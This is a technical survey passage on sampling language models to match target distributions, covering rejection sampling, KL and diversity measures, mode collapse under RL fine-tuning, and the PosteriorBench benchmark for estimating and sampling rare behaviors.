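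When a model generates computer code or structured data, developers often block every next token that would break a rule. This distorts the distribution, as in the earlier "malaria" example, and can also lead to dead ends. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, give the example of a model that may not use words longer than five letters and has already written "a 30-yr fixed mortg", so it cannot finish the last word.

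*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) raises the acceptance rate without distorting the result. The method starts by filtering the base model's outputs. Whenever the sampler generates a text, it records the beginnings it has found that cannot lead to a valid text, removes their probability from future draws, and rescales the rest. This removes only texts that would fail, so the valid ones keep their relative probabilities and the output follows the target exactly throughout.

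When generating test files for a database program, their sampler in some cases accepted 5% to 30% of texts after 100 samples. An older method that excludes only the failures it has already seen accepted fewer than 1% after 1,000. The accepted texts match the target distribution exactly, so the forward KL from the target to the adjusted proposal equals the negative logarithm of the acceptance rate. This is 3.0 nats at a 5% acceptance rate and 1.2 nats at 30%. Their sampler depends on a checker that can reject an unfinished text. A grammar checker can do this, but a checker for happy endings usually cannot.

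If a sampler stops at the first accepted text, 1 divided by the number of draws overestimates the acceptance rate on average. At Gemma-2B's rate of 0.0023, the expected value of this estimate is 0.014, about six times the true rate. Lipkin and colleagues apply rejection sampling to single tokens and use a standard correction that also works for whole texts. The sampler continues until it has L + 1 acceptances, with L at least 1, and the estimate is L divided by one less than the total number of draws. This estimate is unbiased, as is the simple proportion accepted when the number of draws is fixed in advance.

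### Which rate carries which information

An acceptance rate means little without the rule that produced it. The lopsided model has a different rate under each of the three rules, and each rate supports a different conclusion:

| Rule for keeping an answer | Acceptance rate | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling with the largest weight, M = 12 | 13% | The model's forward KL from the graded target is at most 2.01 nats |
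| Quasi-rejection sampling with a cap of 4 | 23% | With Z known, the kept answers are within 0.44 of the graded target in total variation |
| Filter that passes only C and D | 50% | The model's forward KL from the pass/fail target is at least 0.69 nats |

Developers report the filter's acceptance rate most often, but it does not measure how often each passing answer appears relative to the others. That mix is known only for an unmodified base model, whose passing answers follow the pass/fail target exactly at any acceptance rate above zero.

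## Diversity measures and what to compare them with

An acceptance rate does not show whether the accepted answers are varied. Researchers usually check this with a diversity score, which they can compute from only samples or their probabilities, without estimating Z. A model's score is evidence of closeness to the target only when compared with the target's own score, and even then two very different distributions can have the same score.

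### What each measure detects

| Measure | Calculation | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy per token | Average of −log π(x) over the samples, divided by their average length | How widely the model spreads its probability | Whether wording or content varies |
| Self-BLEU | Share of each sample's word sequences that also occur in other samples | Repeated phrases | One answer in many wordings |
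| Embedding similarity | A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, and the score is the average similarity over all pairs | Similar topics and meanings | Small but important differences, such as one changed digit |
| Distinct kinds of answer | Sort the samples into classes and count the classes | Loss of whole kinds of answer | How evenly the samples fall into the classes |
| pass@k | Chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds | Problems that the model can no longer solve | Variety among correct answers to one problem |

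For Self-BLEU and embedding similarity, lower scores mean more diversity.

Suppose someone asks two models to name a cat. The first answers "How about Milo", "Milo would suit a cat", "My pick is Milo" or "You could call it Milo", each a quarter of the time. The second answers "How about" followed by Milo, Luna, Felix or Pepper, also a quarter each. The first model's answers have no two-word sequences in common, while the second model's answers all share "How about", which is half of the two-word sequences in each. Word overlap therefore ranks the first model as more diverse, although that model always suggests the same name. The entropy of the whole answer is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, for both models. It is the sum of the entropy of the name and the average entropy of the wording for a given name. The first model's entropy comes entirely from the wording, and the second's entirely from the name.

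The measures can disagree in practice too. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model with a reward model and scored its answers to creative questions in three ways, with higher scores meaning more diversity. GRPO raised the score for distinct word sequences from 0.413 to 0.497 but lowered the embedding score from 0.220 to 0.193. The average number of distinct kinds of answer fell only from 4.01 to 3.96, with standard errors of about 0.25.

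Counting the kinds of answer gives a 99-to-1 split the same score as an even split. Two indices from ecology account for the share s of each kind. The Shannon index is the entropy of the shares, −Σ s ln s, and the Simpson index, 1 − Σ s², is the chance that two random samples are of different kinds. The count also depends on the number of samples. In the four-answer example, the target produces an average of 2.6 distinct answers in 4 draws and 3.6 in 10. Self-BLEU also rises with the number of samples, because each text has more others to match, so a fair comparison uses the same number of samples for every model.

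For pass@k, an evaluator makes n attempts at a problem, counts the c correct ones, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. With one correct answer in four attempts, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. The average over problems shows how evenly a model spreads its successes. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has a pass@1 of 0.5 and a pass@10 of 0.999. A model that always solves one and never the other scores 0.5 on both.

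### The target as the yardstick

A trained model's diversity should be compared with the target's, not with the base model's or the highest possible diversity. In the four-answer example, the base model's entropy is 1.14 nats and the β = 1 target's is 1.31, so a model that matches this target is more diverse than the base model. If only C and D can pass, the target's entropy is 0.56 nats. A model that always passes can have an entropy of at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so a model could keep the base model's diversity only by giving some failing answers.

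For a pass/fail target, the base model's passing samples follow the target exactly, so they provide its score on any measure. For a graded target, one can reweight samples from a proposal and use

entropy of p = log Z − E_p[log P(x)],

though this brings back the problem of estimating Z.

Kim and colleagues made such a comparison in both of their GUARD tests, which required the word "amazing" or a happy ending. They compared exact samples from the target with the passing outputs of their trained sampler and of a model that they only prompted to meet the condition:

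| Samples | Two-word Self-BLEU | Five-word Self-BLEU | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Amazing": target | 0.315 | 0.032 | 0.365 |
| "Amazing": trained sampler | 0.342 | 0.040 | 0.372 |
| "Amazing": prompting | 0.438 | 0.156 | 0.488 |
| Happy endings: target | 0.744 | 0.337 | 0.876 |
| Happy endings: trained sampler | 0.753 | 0.344 | 0.868 |
| Happy endings: prompting | 0.827 | 0.554 | 0.956 |

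The trained sampler was close to the target on every score, while prompting produced clearly less diverse samples. The loss of diversity was easier to see in longer word sequences. In the "amazing" task, prompted samples had 1.4 times the target's two-word overlap but almost five times its five-word overlap.

In the story task, the trained sampler's two-word overlap was 0.753, close to the target's 0.744. The target's overlap is high partly because the samples continue a given opening. Without the target's score for comparison, the sampler's overlap would look like a severe loss of diversity. The sampler's embedding similarity was 0.008 lower than the target's, so treating more diversity as always better would mean ranking the sampler above the distribution it was supposed to match. That difference may also be noise, which one can check by splitting the target's samples into two halves and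 seeing how much their scores differ.

### Equal scores from different distributions

Suppose a model gives A, B, C and D the probabilities 0.1875, 0.3125, 0.125 and 0.375. These are the β = 1 target's probabilities with A and B swapped and C and D swapped. Entropy, the Simpson index and the expected number of distinct answers depend only on the list of probabilities, so they are the same for the model and the target. If C and D count as correct, pass@k is also the same for every k, and so is the average reward. Yet the model's reverse and forward KL are both 0.34 nats, and its total variation distance from the target is 0.375. By all three measures, it is further from the target than the untrained base model.

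The difference does show up in drift from the base model, which is 0.56 nats for the trained model and 0.22 nats for the target. As shown earlier, when the two have the same average reward, the model's extra drift equals the reverse KL.

In a milder case from the GUARD results, the trained sampler's diversity scores for "amazing" nearly matched the target's, but the forward KL of Kim and colleagues' best sampler was still 0.633 nats after filtering. Matching diversity scores are only weak evidence that two distributions are the same, although a clear difference in diversity proves that they differ.

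### When the target itself is narrow

Researchers call the loss of variety in training mode collapse, and they often treat it as a failure of optimization. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the target is often narrow to begin with, so even perfect optimization would give little variety. Their argument starts from the odds of two answers under the target, in which Z cancels:

p(x)/p(y) = [a(x)/a(y)] × exp([r(x) − r(y)]/β).

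At β = 0.01, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000. At β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, the factor is about 10^43. In the four-answer example, the base model gives C three times the probability of D. If D's reward were 0.1 higher than C's, the β = 0.01 target would make D about 7,300 times as likely as C. A reward model's score can easily be off by that much, so a tiny scoring error could determine which of the two answers the target all but eliminates.

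If two answers have equal rewards, the exponential factor in their odds is 1 for every β, so the target keeps the base model's odds between them. Many mathematics and programming tasks give every correct answer the same reward, so weakening the drift penalty cannot make rarer correct solutions more likely relative to common ones.

Between these cases, β determines which answer is more likely under the target. In one simulation, two good answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and base-model log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. The target makes them equally likely when β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. As predicted, the trained model assigned more probability to the answer with the higher base probability at β = 0.15 and to the one with the higher reward at β = 0.10.

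GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the target. It picks the good answer z with the highest base-model probability and gives every other good answer y the reward r(z) + β log[a(z)/a(y)]. The log term exactly offsets y's lower base-model probability, so all good answers become equally likely under the target. In the example at β = 1, D's unnormalized probability rises to match C's, and the target becomes 0.25, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.30.

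*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the objective of maximizing average reward, and argues that a drift penalty only counteracts the collapse. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. Without a drift penalty, this would give C and D a probability of one half each.

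Both remedies make sense if variety is itself a goal. But a model that matched the MARA target perfectly would have a reverse KL of 0.11 nats from the original target, so its higher diversity would not mean it was closer to that target.

### A narrow target or a failed match

Consider a model that gives C 75% and D 25%, with only about four chances in a million for A and B together. Its entropy is 0.56 nats, half the base model's. Whether this is a failure depends on the target:

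| Target | Target's entropy | Model's entropy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 1.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 5.5 |

The same trained model matches its target perfectly if β = 0.1, where the target is narrow, but has nearly lost half of its target if β = 1. Divergence from the target distinguishes the two cases. Forward KL does so most clearly, provided the samples used to estimate it include texts the trained model may have dropped.

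Comparing the odds of pairs of answers takes less compute. If the trained model matches the target, π(x)/π(y) equals P(x)/P(y) for every pair, and neither ratio requires computing Z. When x and y have equal rewards, the ratios can be compared without knowing β either, which helps when a training algorithm rescales rewards and makes the effective β unclear. The pairs should include texts from the base model, since the trained model may rarely produce the answers it has lost.

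This check casts doubt on how well one of GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments supports their explanation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With an ordinary drift penalty, all but one run collapsed to a single number across a range of β values. Most collapsed to 1, the more likely output under the base model. Because the rewards were equal, the target kept the base model's odds between the two numbers. Runs that always gave 2 therefore missed the target, and runs that always gave 1 matched it only if the base model's odds were already heavily skewed toward 1. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

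Sampling noise can also cause a collapse that the target does not require. Suppose a model gives two equally good answers a probability of 0.5 each, and a noisy training step shifts these to 0.6 and 0.4, with either answer equally likely to gain. Each answer's average probability is still 0.5, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 either way. Huang and colleagues prove a general version for models that repeatedly train on their own samples: if entropy is concave along every possible update (its graph curves downward, as in this example), noise lowers the expected entropy even when the average update is zero. They also predict a fall in entropy when every sample gets a reward of −1, which pushes common answers down, and their experimental results matched this prediction. A drift penalty pulls the odds back toward the base model's, but the pull weakens as β falls.

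### Coverage against precision in theorem proving

In their Lean experiment, Kruszewski and colleagues show what a model loses when its outputs become less diverse on a task that requires correct answers. They call pass@1 precision and pass@256 coverage. They also computed the Shannon index of the tactics (commands that transform a proof goal) and premises (earlier results that a proof uses) across all attempts.

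| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 | Tactic entropy | Premise entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 2.81 | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no drift penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 1.64 | 2.60 |
| GRPO, drift penalty of 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 2.67 | 3.94 |
| GRPO, trained to maximize pass@k | 55.9% | 87.5% | 2.84 | 4.27 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 2.65 | 3.87 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 2.34 | 3.47 |
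| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 1.57 | 2.54 |

Models with more varied tactics and premises generally solved more problems in 256 attempts but fewer on the first. However, the model with the most varied proofs did not have the highest coverage. These indices cover all attempts, so some of the base model's variety may come from failed proofs. Its correct proofs alone would be a better basis for comparison.

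The test set has 200 problems, so each is worth half a percentage point of pass@256. The α = 0.25 model has the highest coverage, but it solves only four more problems than the base model, having gained seven and lost three. The α = 0.999 model gained six and lost 16.

The target itself has no such trade-off, because it would solve every problem the base model can solve on the first attempt. The target's narrowness does not explain the lost problems, since a target with only one correct proof per problem would still solve them all. The losses must come from the trained model's failure to match the target, including failure to generalize, because the test problems were not in the training set. This agrees with Kruszewski and colleagues' conclusion that the target is sound and the divergence used in training causes the loss, and with Dymetman's argument described earlier.

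Kruszewski and colleagues also derive a formula that explains why α acts as a dial between precision and coverage. If s is the model's pass rate and π⁺ is the model conditioned on passing, their divergence splits into

D_α(π, p) = (1 − s^α)/(α(1 − α)) + s^α D_α(π⁺, p).

As in the earlier split of forward KL, the first term penalizes failures and the second penalizes a wrong mix of correct answers. As α approaches 1, the first term grows without limit while the second stays finite.

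In the three-answer example, two answers are correct and the target gives each a probability of 0.5. One model gives the two correct answers equal probability but answers correctly only 66% of the time. A second model answers correctly 90% of the time but gives one correct answer eight times as often as the other. At α = 0.1, the first model is closer to the target, with a divergence of 0.45 against 0.56 for the second. The second model is closer at α = 0.5 (0.58 against 0.75) and at α = 0.9 (1.33 against 3.47).

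### Matching distributions during training

Two methods from 2026 train a model to match a distribution over its sampled answers. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a matching term to GRPO. Within each group of sampled answers, an answer's target share is proportional to exp(r(x)/β), a formula that omits the base model's probabilities. The model's share for that answer is proportional to the exponential of its average log-probability per token. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sets of shares.

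On hard optimization problems, such as finding short routes, the method scored 43.9% on text problems, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% on problems with images, compared with 38.4%. Solutions were scored against those of near-optimal solvers. Mathematical reasoning improved by 2.0%.

These scores measure the quality of solutions, not their diversity or closeness to a target. Averaging per token also makes the matching term favor a much narrower distribution than the paper describes. Suppose two 100-token answers have rewards that differ by 0.1, and β = 1. Under the target, the better answer is e^0.1, or about 1.11, times as likely as the other. But the matching term requires their average log-probabilities per token to differ by 0.1, which makes the better answer e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely over 100 tokens. The paper states that perfect matching would make the model sample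 answers in proportion to exp(r(x)/β), but that is true only if the log-probabilities are not divided by length. The gains are evidence that the extra term helps, but the explanation that it helps by preserving the right distribution needs separate evidence.

*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) lets developers choose the shares of different types of answer. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve mathematics problems in five natural languages and programming problems in five programming languages. They used two targets, one with a fifth of the answers in each language and one with a third in each of three languages and none in the other two.

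For each problem, the program samples 16 answers, counts the languages, and rewards answers in underrepresented languages. In the simplest version, the reward is the target share minus the observed share. If the target is 0.2 for both English and Hindi, and half the answers are in English and one is in Hindi, an English answer gets 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and the Hindi answer gets 0.2 − 0.0625 ≈ 0.14. A forward-KL version divides the target share by the observed share and subtracts 1, giving −0.6 and 2.2. The researchers combined this reward with one for correctness, using four weightings and three random seeds.

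A language that does not appear in a group of 16 answers gets no reward, and a language the model uses in 2% of its answers would be absent from 72% of groups. The original model wrote almost all its mathematics in English and almost all its programs in Python, so the researchers first fine-tuned it to use all five languages about equally.

Training from that starting point for correctness alone undid much of the balance. The model concentrated on Chinese for grade-school mathematics and Spanish for competition mathematics, and largely returned to Python for programming. The target conditioned on correctness would be this lopsided only if the other languages nearly always failed. If the languages start at a fifth each and their pass rates on a problem range evenly from 60% to 90%, their shares in the target run only from 16% to 24%. The concentration therefore looks like a failure to match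 the target.

Kulkarni and colleagues measured the remaining mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the observed and chosen shares, using 200 new problems with four answers each. A model that uses only one language has a divergence of 0.42 nats from equal shares. With the unequal target, rewards based on KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence brought the shares closer to the target than the simple difference did. Accuracy fell somewhat as the match improved.

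Matching the shares of languages controls only one property of the answers. A model could have the right share of Hindi answers even if all its Hindi answers to a given problem were identical.

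## A benchmark with exact target samples

Most of the divergences in earlier sections depend on an estimate of log Z or on samples from the model under test, so they can fail to detect what that model misses. Xun and colleagues avoid both problems in PosteriorBench by sampling a small model a billion times before they test any method. The target is the small model's distribution conditioned on a behavior, such as swearing. This is the tilted target with a pass/fail reward. They want to know how little compute it takes to build a sampler for behaviors too rare to study by ordinary sampling.

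### Collecting the exact samples

Xun and colleagues picked 20 short prompts at random from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, they drew 50 million responses of at most 50 tokens from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a chat model with 0.8 billion parameters that serves as the base model here. They then used simple text-matching rules to label every response for seven behaviors:

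- an em dash,
- a Chinese character,
- a mention of ChatGPT,
- a mention of goblins,
- a common swear word,
- the same word three or more times in a row,
- phrasing such as "it's not X, it's Y".

A response counts as a hit if it shows the behavior. The base model's hits are exact samples from the target, and their share of all responses gives Z. Of the 140 pairs of prompt and behavior, 108 had at least 500 hits. For each behavior, the researchers chose the pairs with the lowest, median and highest Z, which gave 21 tasks with Z from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They set aside 250 hits per task for scoring and withheld them from every method.

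With 500 hits, the standard error of Z is below 5%, or about 0.05 nats in log Z. The samplers in the benchmark differ by many nats, so this error hardly matters.

### The scoring rules

A method receives the base model and a function that identifies hits. It must return a sampler π that can generate responses and compute the probability of any response. Scoring has four steps:

1. Draw 1,024 responses from the sampler and count the hits.
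2. If fewer than 10% are hits, give the method a fallback score.
3. Otherwise, compute the probabilities that the base model and the sampler give to the 250 held-out hits and to up to 128 of the sampler's own hits.
4. Use Z and the hit rate to normalize these probabilities, then estimate the forward and reverse KL between the target p and π⁺, the sampler conditioned on producing a hit.

Both divergences are computed only on hits, which keeps the reverse KL finite. But if misses didn't affect the score at all, the base model would score best, since its hits follow the target exactly. The 10% minimum rules out the base model on all but the easiest task. A limit of two model inferences per response also rules out sampling from the base model until a hit appears.

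A single missed hit could still make the forward KL infinite, so Xun and colleagues limit each response's contribution to 50 nats:

capped forward KL = E_p[min{log(p(x)/π⁺(x)), 50}].

In the four-answer example with only C and D as hits, the target probabilities are 0.75 for C and 0.25 for D. With a cap of 50, a sampler that always answers C has a forward KL of 0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 × 50, or 12.3 nats, while its reverse KL is only 0.29. The cap determines how heavily the forward KL penalizes missing texts. It would be 2.3 nats with a cap of 10 and 49.8 with a cap of 200.

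The researchers therefore repeated their main comparisons with caps of 10, 20, 100 and 200, and the conclusions did not change. Among samplers that reached the minimum hit rate, excluding one that only repeats stored responses, fewer than 5% of held-out hits reached the 50-nat cap. The cap mainly determines the score of failed samplers.

A method that fails on a task receives the score of a sampler that always returns the same hit, written by another language model. This sampler's capped forward KL is 50 nats on every task, so each failure adds 50/21, or about 2.4 nats, to a method's average over the 21 tasks. Excluding failures would favor methods that fail on the hardest tasks, but including them means the average mixes failure with poor fidelity. Steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, failed on nine tasks, so failures alone account for about 21 nats of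 its average.

### Counting the cost

Xun and colleagues measure the computation needed to build a sampler by counting model inferences. Generating a response, computing a response's probability and taking a gradient step on a response each count as one. For the training methods, the actual computation was always less than twice this count. The count is most accurate for fine-tuning on exact samples, where the number of arithmetic operations was at most 1.08 times the count, compared with up to 1.91 times for one of its competitors, so a more exact measure would probably favor fine-tuning.

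The count for fine-tuning also includes every draw needed to find its hits, even though the researchers took the hits from their existing collection. The count understates the computation used by methods that search for good prompts, because it leaves out the outside language model that writes them.

### Fidelity at equal cost

Prompt selection and steering improved little beyond about 100,000 inferences, even though there were many candidates to try. In the largest searches, a language model wrote 131,072 system prompts (instructions placed before the user's message) for each task, and the researchers sampled 16 responses with each prompt, which takes over two million inferences per task.

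Fine-tuning on exact samples kept improving and caught up after about a million inferences. The only earlier training method to beat it with the same amount of compute was GFlowNet fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own samples to produce each hit in proportion to the hit's probability under the base model. With the most compute it was given, GFlowNet fine-tuning had a slightly lower reverse KL, but the difference was less than one standard error.

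The table compares five training methods at about 500,000 inferences. Contrastive twists are the learned forecasts from twisted sequential Monte Carlo, used here without resampling. GDC and KL-DPG both minimize forward KL, but GDC samples from an earlier version of the model, while KL-DPG samples from the current one. Each cell lists the capped forward KL, then the reverse KL, in nats.

| Method | 10% minimum hit rate | 1% minimum hit rate | Median hit rate under each minimum |
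|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on exact samples | 10.0, 17.2 | 4.6, 7.4 | 24%, 7.9% |
| GFlowNet | 13.5, 20.5 | 12.6, 20.1 | 91%, 81% |
| Contrastive twists | 18.6, 19.2 | 18.7, 20.0 | 44%, 23% |
| GDC | 22.7, 26.8 | 18.9, 19.8 | 29%, 10% |
| KL-DPG | 36.4, 68.1 | 31.0, 47.0 | 21%, 6.2% |

The earlier methods failed mostly on tasks where Z is below 1 in 10,000. They learn from the hits they draw, and with yes-or-no labels they learn nothing until the first hit. Training on Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Go and colleagues recommended as a default, did not help. In a single run on 12 of the tasks, it scored 35.6 and 75.1 nats, compared with 35.1 and 66.2 for KL-DPG.

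Lowering the minimum hit rate to 1% cut both divergences of the fine-tuned models by more than half, because the researchers could then submit earlier checkpoints. Filtering at the lower hit rate takes about three times as many samples, an increase of about 1.1 nats (the logarithm of 24/7.9), which is far less than the 5.4-nat reduction in forward KL. This suggests that fine-tuning often had to continue past the point where the model's hits best matched the target in order to reach a 10% hit rate.

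The fine-tuned model did more than memorize its training hits, since it had lower KL in both directions on every task than a sampler that repeated the training responses at random. That sampler had a capped forward KL of exactly 50, because none of the held-out hits appeared among the training responses.

Common behaviors are also much easier, with divergences well below the averages. When the model reviewed *The Old Man and the Sea*, about 2.5% of its responses contained an em dash. At the largest budget, the fine-tuned model's divergences on that task were only 0.4 and 0.3 nats.

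### Three samplers for one rare behavior

For the prompt "what does 'get sandbagged' mean?", about 1 response in 18,000 contains the swear word. Three of the samplers for this task show what different divergences look like in text:

| Sampler | Inferences to build | Hit rate | Capped forward KL | Reverse KL | Sample response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on exact samples | 3,700,000 | 18% | 3.1 | 4.3 | An explanation of the phrase, with the swear word in the definition |
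| Best selected prompt | 19,000 | 28% | 25.1 | 25.2 | A disjointed outburst |
| Steering | 33,000 | 20% | 50.0 | 47.3 | Nonsense containing the swear word |

The target's samples look like the fine-tuned model's, with the swear word inside an otherwise ordinary explanation. All three samplers exceed the minimum hit rate, and the worst two are easy to build. Steering's forward KL of 50.0 means nearly all the held-out hits reached the cap, so its true forward KL could be much higher.

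The two divergences are not always as close as they are here. On a task that required a mention of ChatGPT, contrastive twists had a reverse KL of 3.9 nats but a forward KL of 23.7 nats. The samples that mentioned ChatGPT were plausible but covered little of the target distribution.

### Choosing, mixing and blending samplers

A developer who has written a thousand prompts needs a way to pick one without exact samples. Picking the prompt with the highest hit rate worked worst. For the em-dash review, this method yielded a prompt that told the model to mark section headings with em dashes. That prompt had a hit rate of 99%, but its divergences were 23.0 and 32.9 nats. The best method yielded a prompt that asked for em dashes within normal prose. Its hit rate was 17%, and its divergences were 11.2 and 16.0 nats.

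This method scores each prompt by

log(hit rate) + average of log[a(x)/π(x)] over its hits,

which estimates log Z − KL(π⁺||p). All the prompts for a task have the same log Z, so ranking them by this score ranks them by reverse KL, and nobody needs to know Z. Xun and colleagues use a version that pulls scores based on few hits toward the average, so that a prompt cannot win through a few lucky samples. In the four-answer example with C and D as hits, the lopsided model has a hit rate of 50% and a score of −2.56. The well-trained model has a hit rate of 45% and a score of −1.61, almost exactly log Z, because its hits nearly match the target.

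Using a mixture of up to 16 of the best prompts, with one drawn at random for each response, lowered the forward KL and left the reverse KL about the same. The weights are chosen to make each prompt's share of the hits proportional to exp(−reverse KL). If one sampler always answers C and another always answers D, their reverse KLs are 0.29 and 1.39 nats, so the rule gives them shares of 0.75 and 0.25. The mixture then equals the target, although each sampler alone has an infinite forward KL. With equal weights, the reverse KL rose once the mixture had more than four prompts.

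Blending a sampler with the original model also lowered both divergences for every method the researchers tried it on, and it generally helped most where the divergences were high. The blended sampler averages the two models' next-token probabilities for a chosen number of tokens, and then the original model finishes the response alone. Blending requires a second inference for each response.

### Estimating how rare a behavior is

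Blending comes from Angell, Singhal and colleagues (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026), who used steered models as importance-sampling proposals to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. They report matching direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This is a much better result for steering than on PosteriorBench, but they tested different behaviors and their reference estimates were less precise.

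Angell and colleagues compared their results for 313 harmful requests with direct estimates, each based on 10,000 sampled answers. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that none of the 10,000 answers is harmful. They excluded requests for which this happened, so the remaining direct estimates at that probability average 1.6 times the true value. The comparison is therefore much more informative about moderately rare answers than about the rarest ones.

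Xun and colleagues could check estimates of Z against 50 million samples. With 960 draws from each sampler, the average error of the best prompt methods leveled off at 3 to 4.5 nats, or a factor of 20 to 90 in Z. The fine-tuned models at the largest budget had an average error of 1.4 nats, a factor of four, and blending reduced it to 1.2 nats.

Samplers with lower KL tended to estimate Z more accurately. Across the 4,968 samplers that reached the minimum hit rate, the size of the log error had a rank correlation of 0.90 with capped forward KL and 0.85 with reverse KL. The exp(L) rule explains most of this. Under this rule, a sampler needs about exp(forward KL of its hits)/hit rate draws, which on the swearing task is about 120 for the fine-tuned model and 280 billion for the selected prompt. The original model produces a hit about every 18,000 draws, so the prompt is worse than the original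 model for estimating Z. Samplers that needed fewer than 960 draws by this rule had a median log error of only −0.07 nats, while most of the others gave estimates that were too low.

Even the fine-tuned model is not worth building just to estimate Z. The 3.7 million inferences used to build it would have yielded about 208 hits from the original model, enough to estimate Z with a standard error of 7%. Building it makes sense for someone who needs many more hits than that and can accept hits whose distribution is 3 or 4 nats from the target, since each new hit takes about six draws instead of 18,000.

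*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability without building a sampler. The method generates many responses in parallel from the original model and periodically sorts the unfinished texts into groups. It then copies texts in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The sum of the hits' final weights is an unbiased estimate of Z, however the texts are grouped.

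In one test, each method used 14,336 samples per run to estimate the probability of a toxic story, which was about 1 in 80,000. Over 40 runs, the standard deviation of the estimates was 2.0 × 10^−5 for the best version of the new method, 4.3 × 10^−5 for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 3.7 × 10^−5 for the method of Angell and colleagues. Direct sampling with the same budget would have a standard deviation of 2.9 × 10^−5, lower than both competing methods. The best version of the new method would need about half as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision, but this advantage depended on a good choice of groups. Grouping by the toxicity score alone made the new method worse than direct sampling.

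Liu and colleagues also rank the methods by how close their average estimates are to a reference value. That value is based on only about 13 toxic stories in a million samples, so its standard error is roughly 28%, which is too large to separate most of the averages.

### Larger models, longer responses and graded rewards

To see whether the results depend on the small model, Xun and colleagues tested prompts and steering on two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, using two tasks for each. The divergences remained high, the same selection score worked best, and blending still helped. They left out fine-tuning because it required too much compute, so its advantage at this scale is untested.

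They also tried two behaviors that require judgment to recognize: encouraging the user to commit suicide and claiming to have a physical body. Both come from *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of over 1,300 unexpected behavior patterns. Responses could be up to 2,048 tokens long, and one counted as showing the behavior only if two language-model judges agreed that it did.

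Every method did worse than on the main benchmark, although the behaviors were only moderately rare, at about 2 and 9 in 10,000. Response length is part of the reason, because KL adds up over tokens. A cap of 50 nats allows an average of 1 nat per token in a 50-token response but only 0.024 nats per token in a 2,048-token response, so long responses can reach the cap through small, steady errors.

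The 10% minimum again put fine-tuning at a disadvantage, because only late checkpoints that had overfitted the training responses reached it. With a 1% minimum, fine-tuning had the lowest KL divergence in both directions on claims of a physical body and the lowest reverse KL on encouragement of suicide.

The results are hardest to extend to graded rewards, which PosteriorBench omits by design. Xun and colleagues argue that most behaviors of interest either occur or do not, and that each would need its own score for near misses. But a developer who trains with a reward model has a score for every response, so methods that learn from their own samples can improve before they find a high-scoring one. Partly for this reason, Zhao and colleagues used a classifier's probability of toxicity instead of a strict threshold. With that target, their contrastive twists did about as well as training on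 forward KL. The ranking on PosteriorBench might therefore change with a graded target.

The published collection of responses is large enough to provide exact samples from the graded target by rejection sampling. For a reward between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, one could keep each response x with probability exp((r(x) − 1)/β). Even in the worst case, about 2,300 of a prompt's 50 million responses would remain, nine times as many as each current task uses for scoring.
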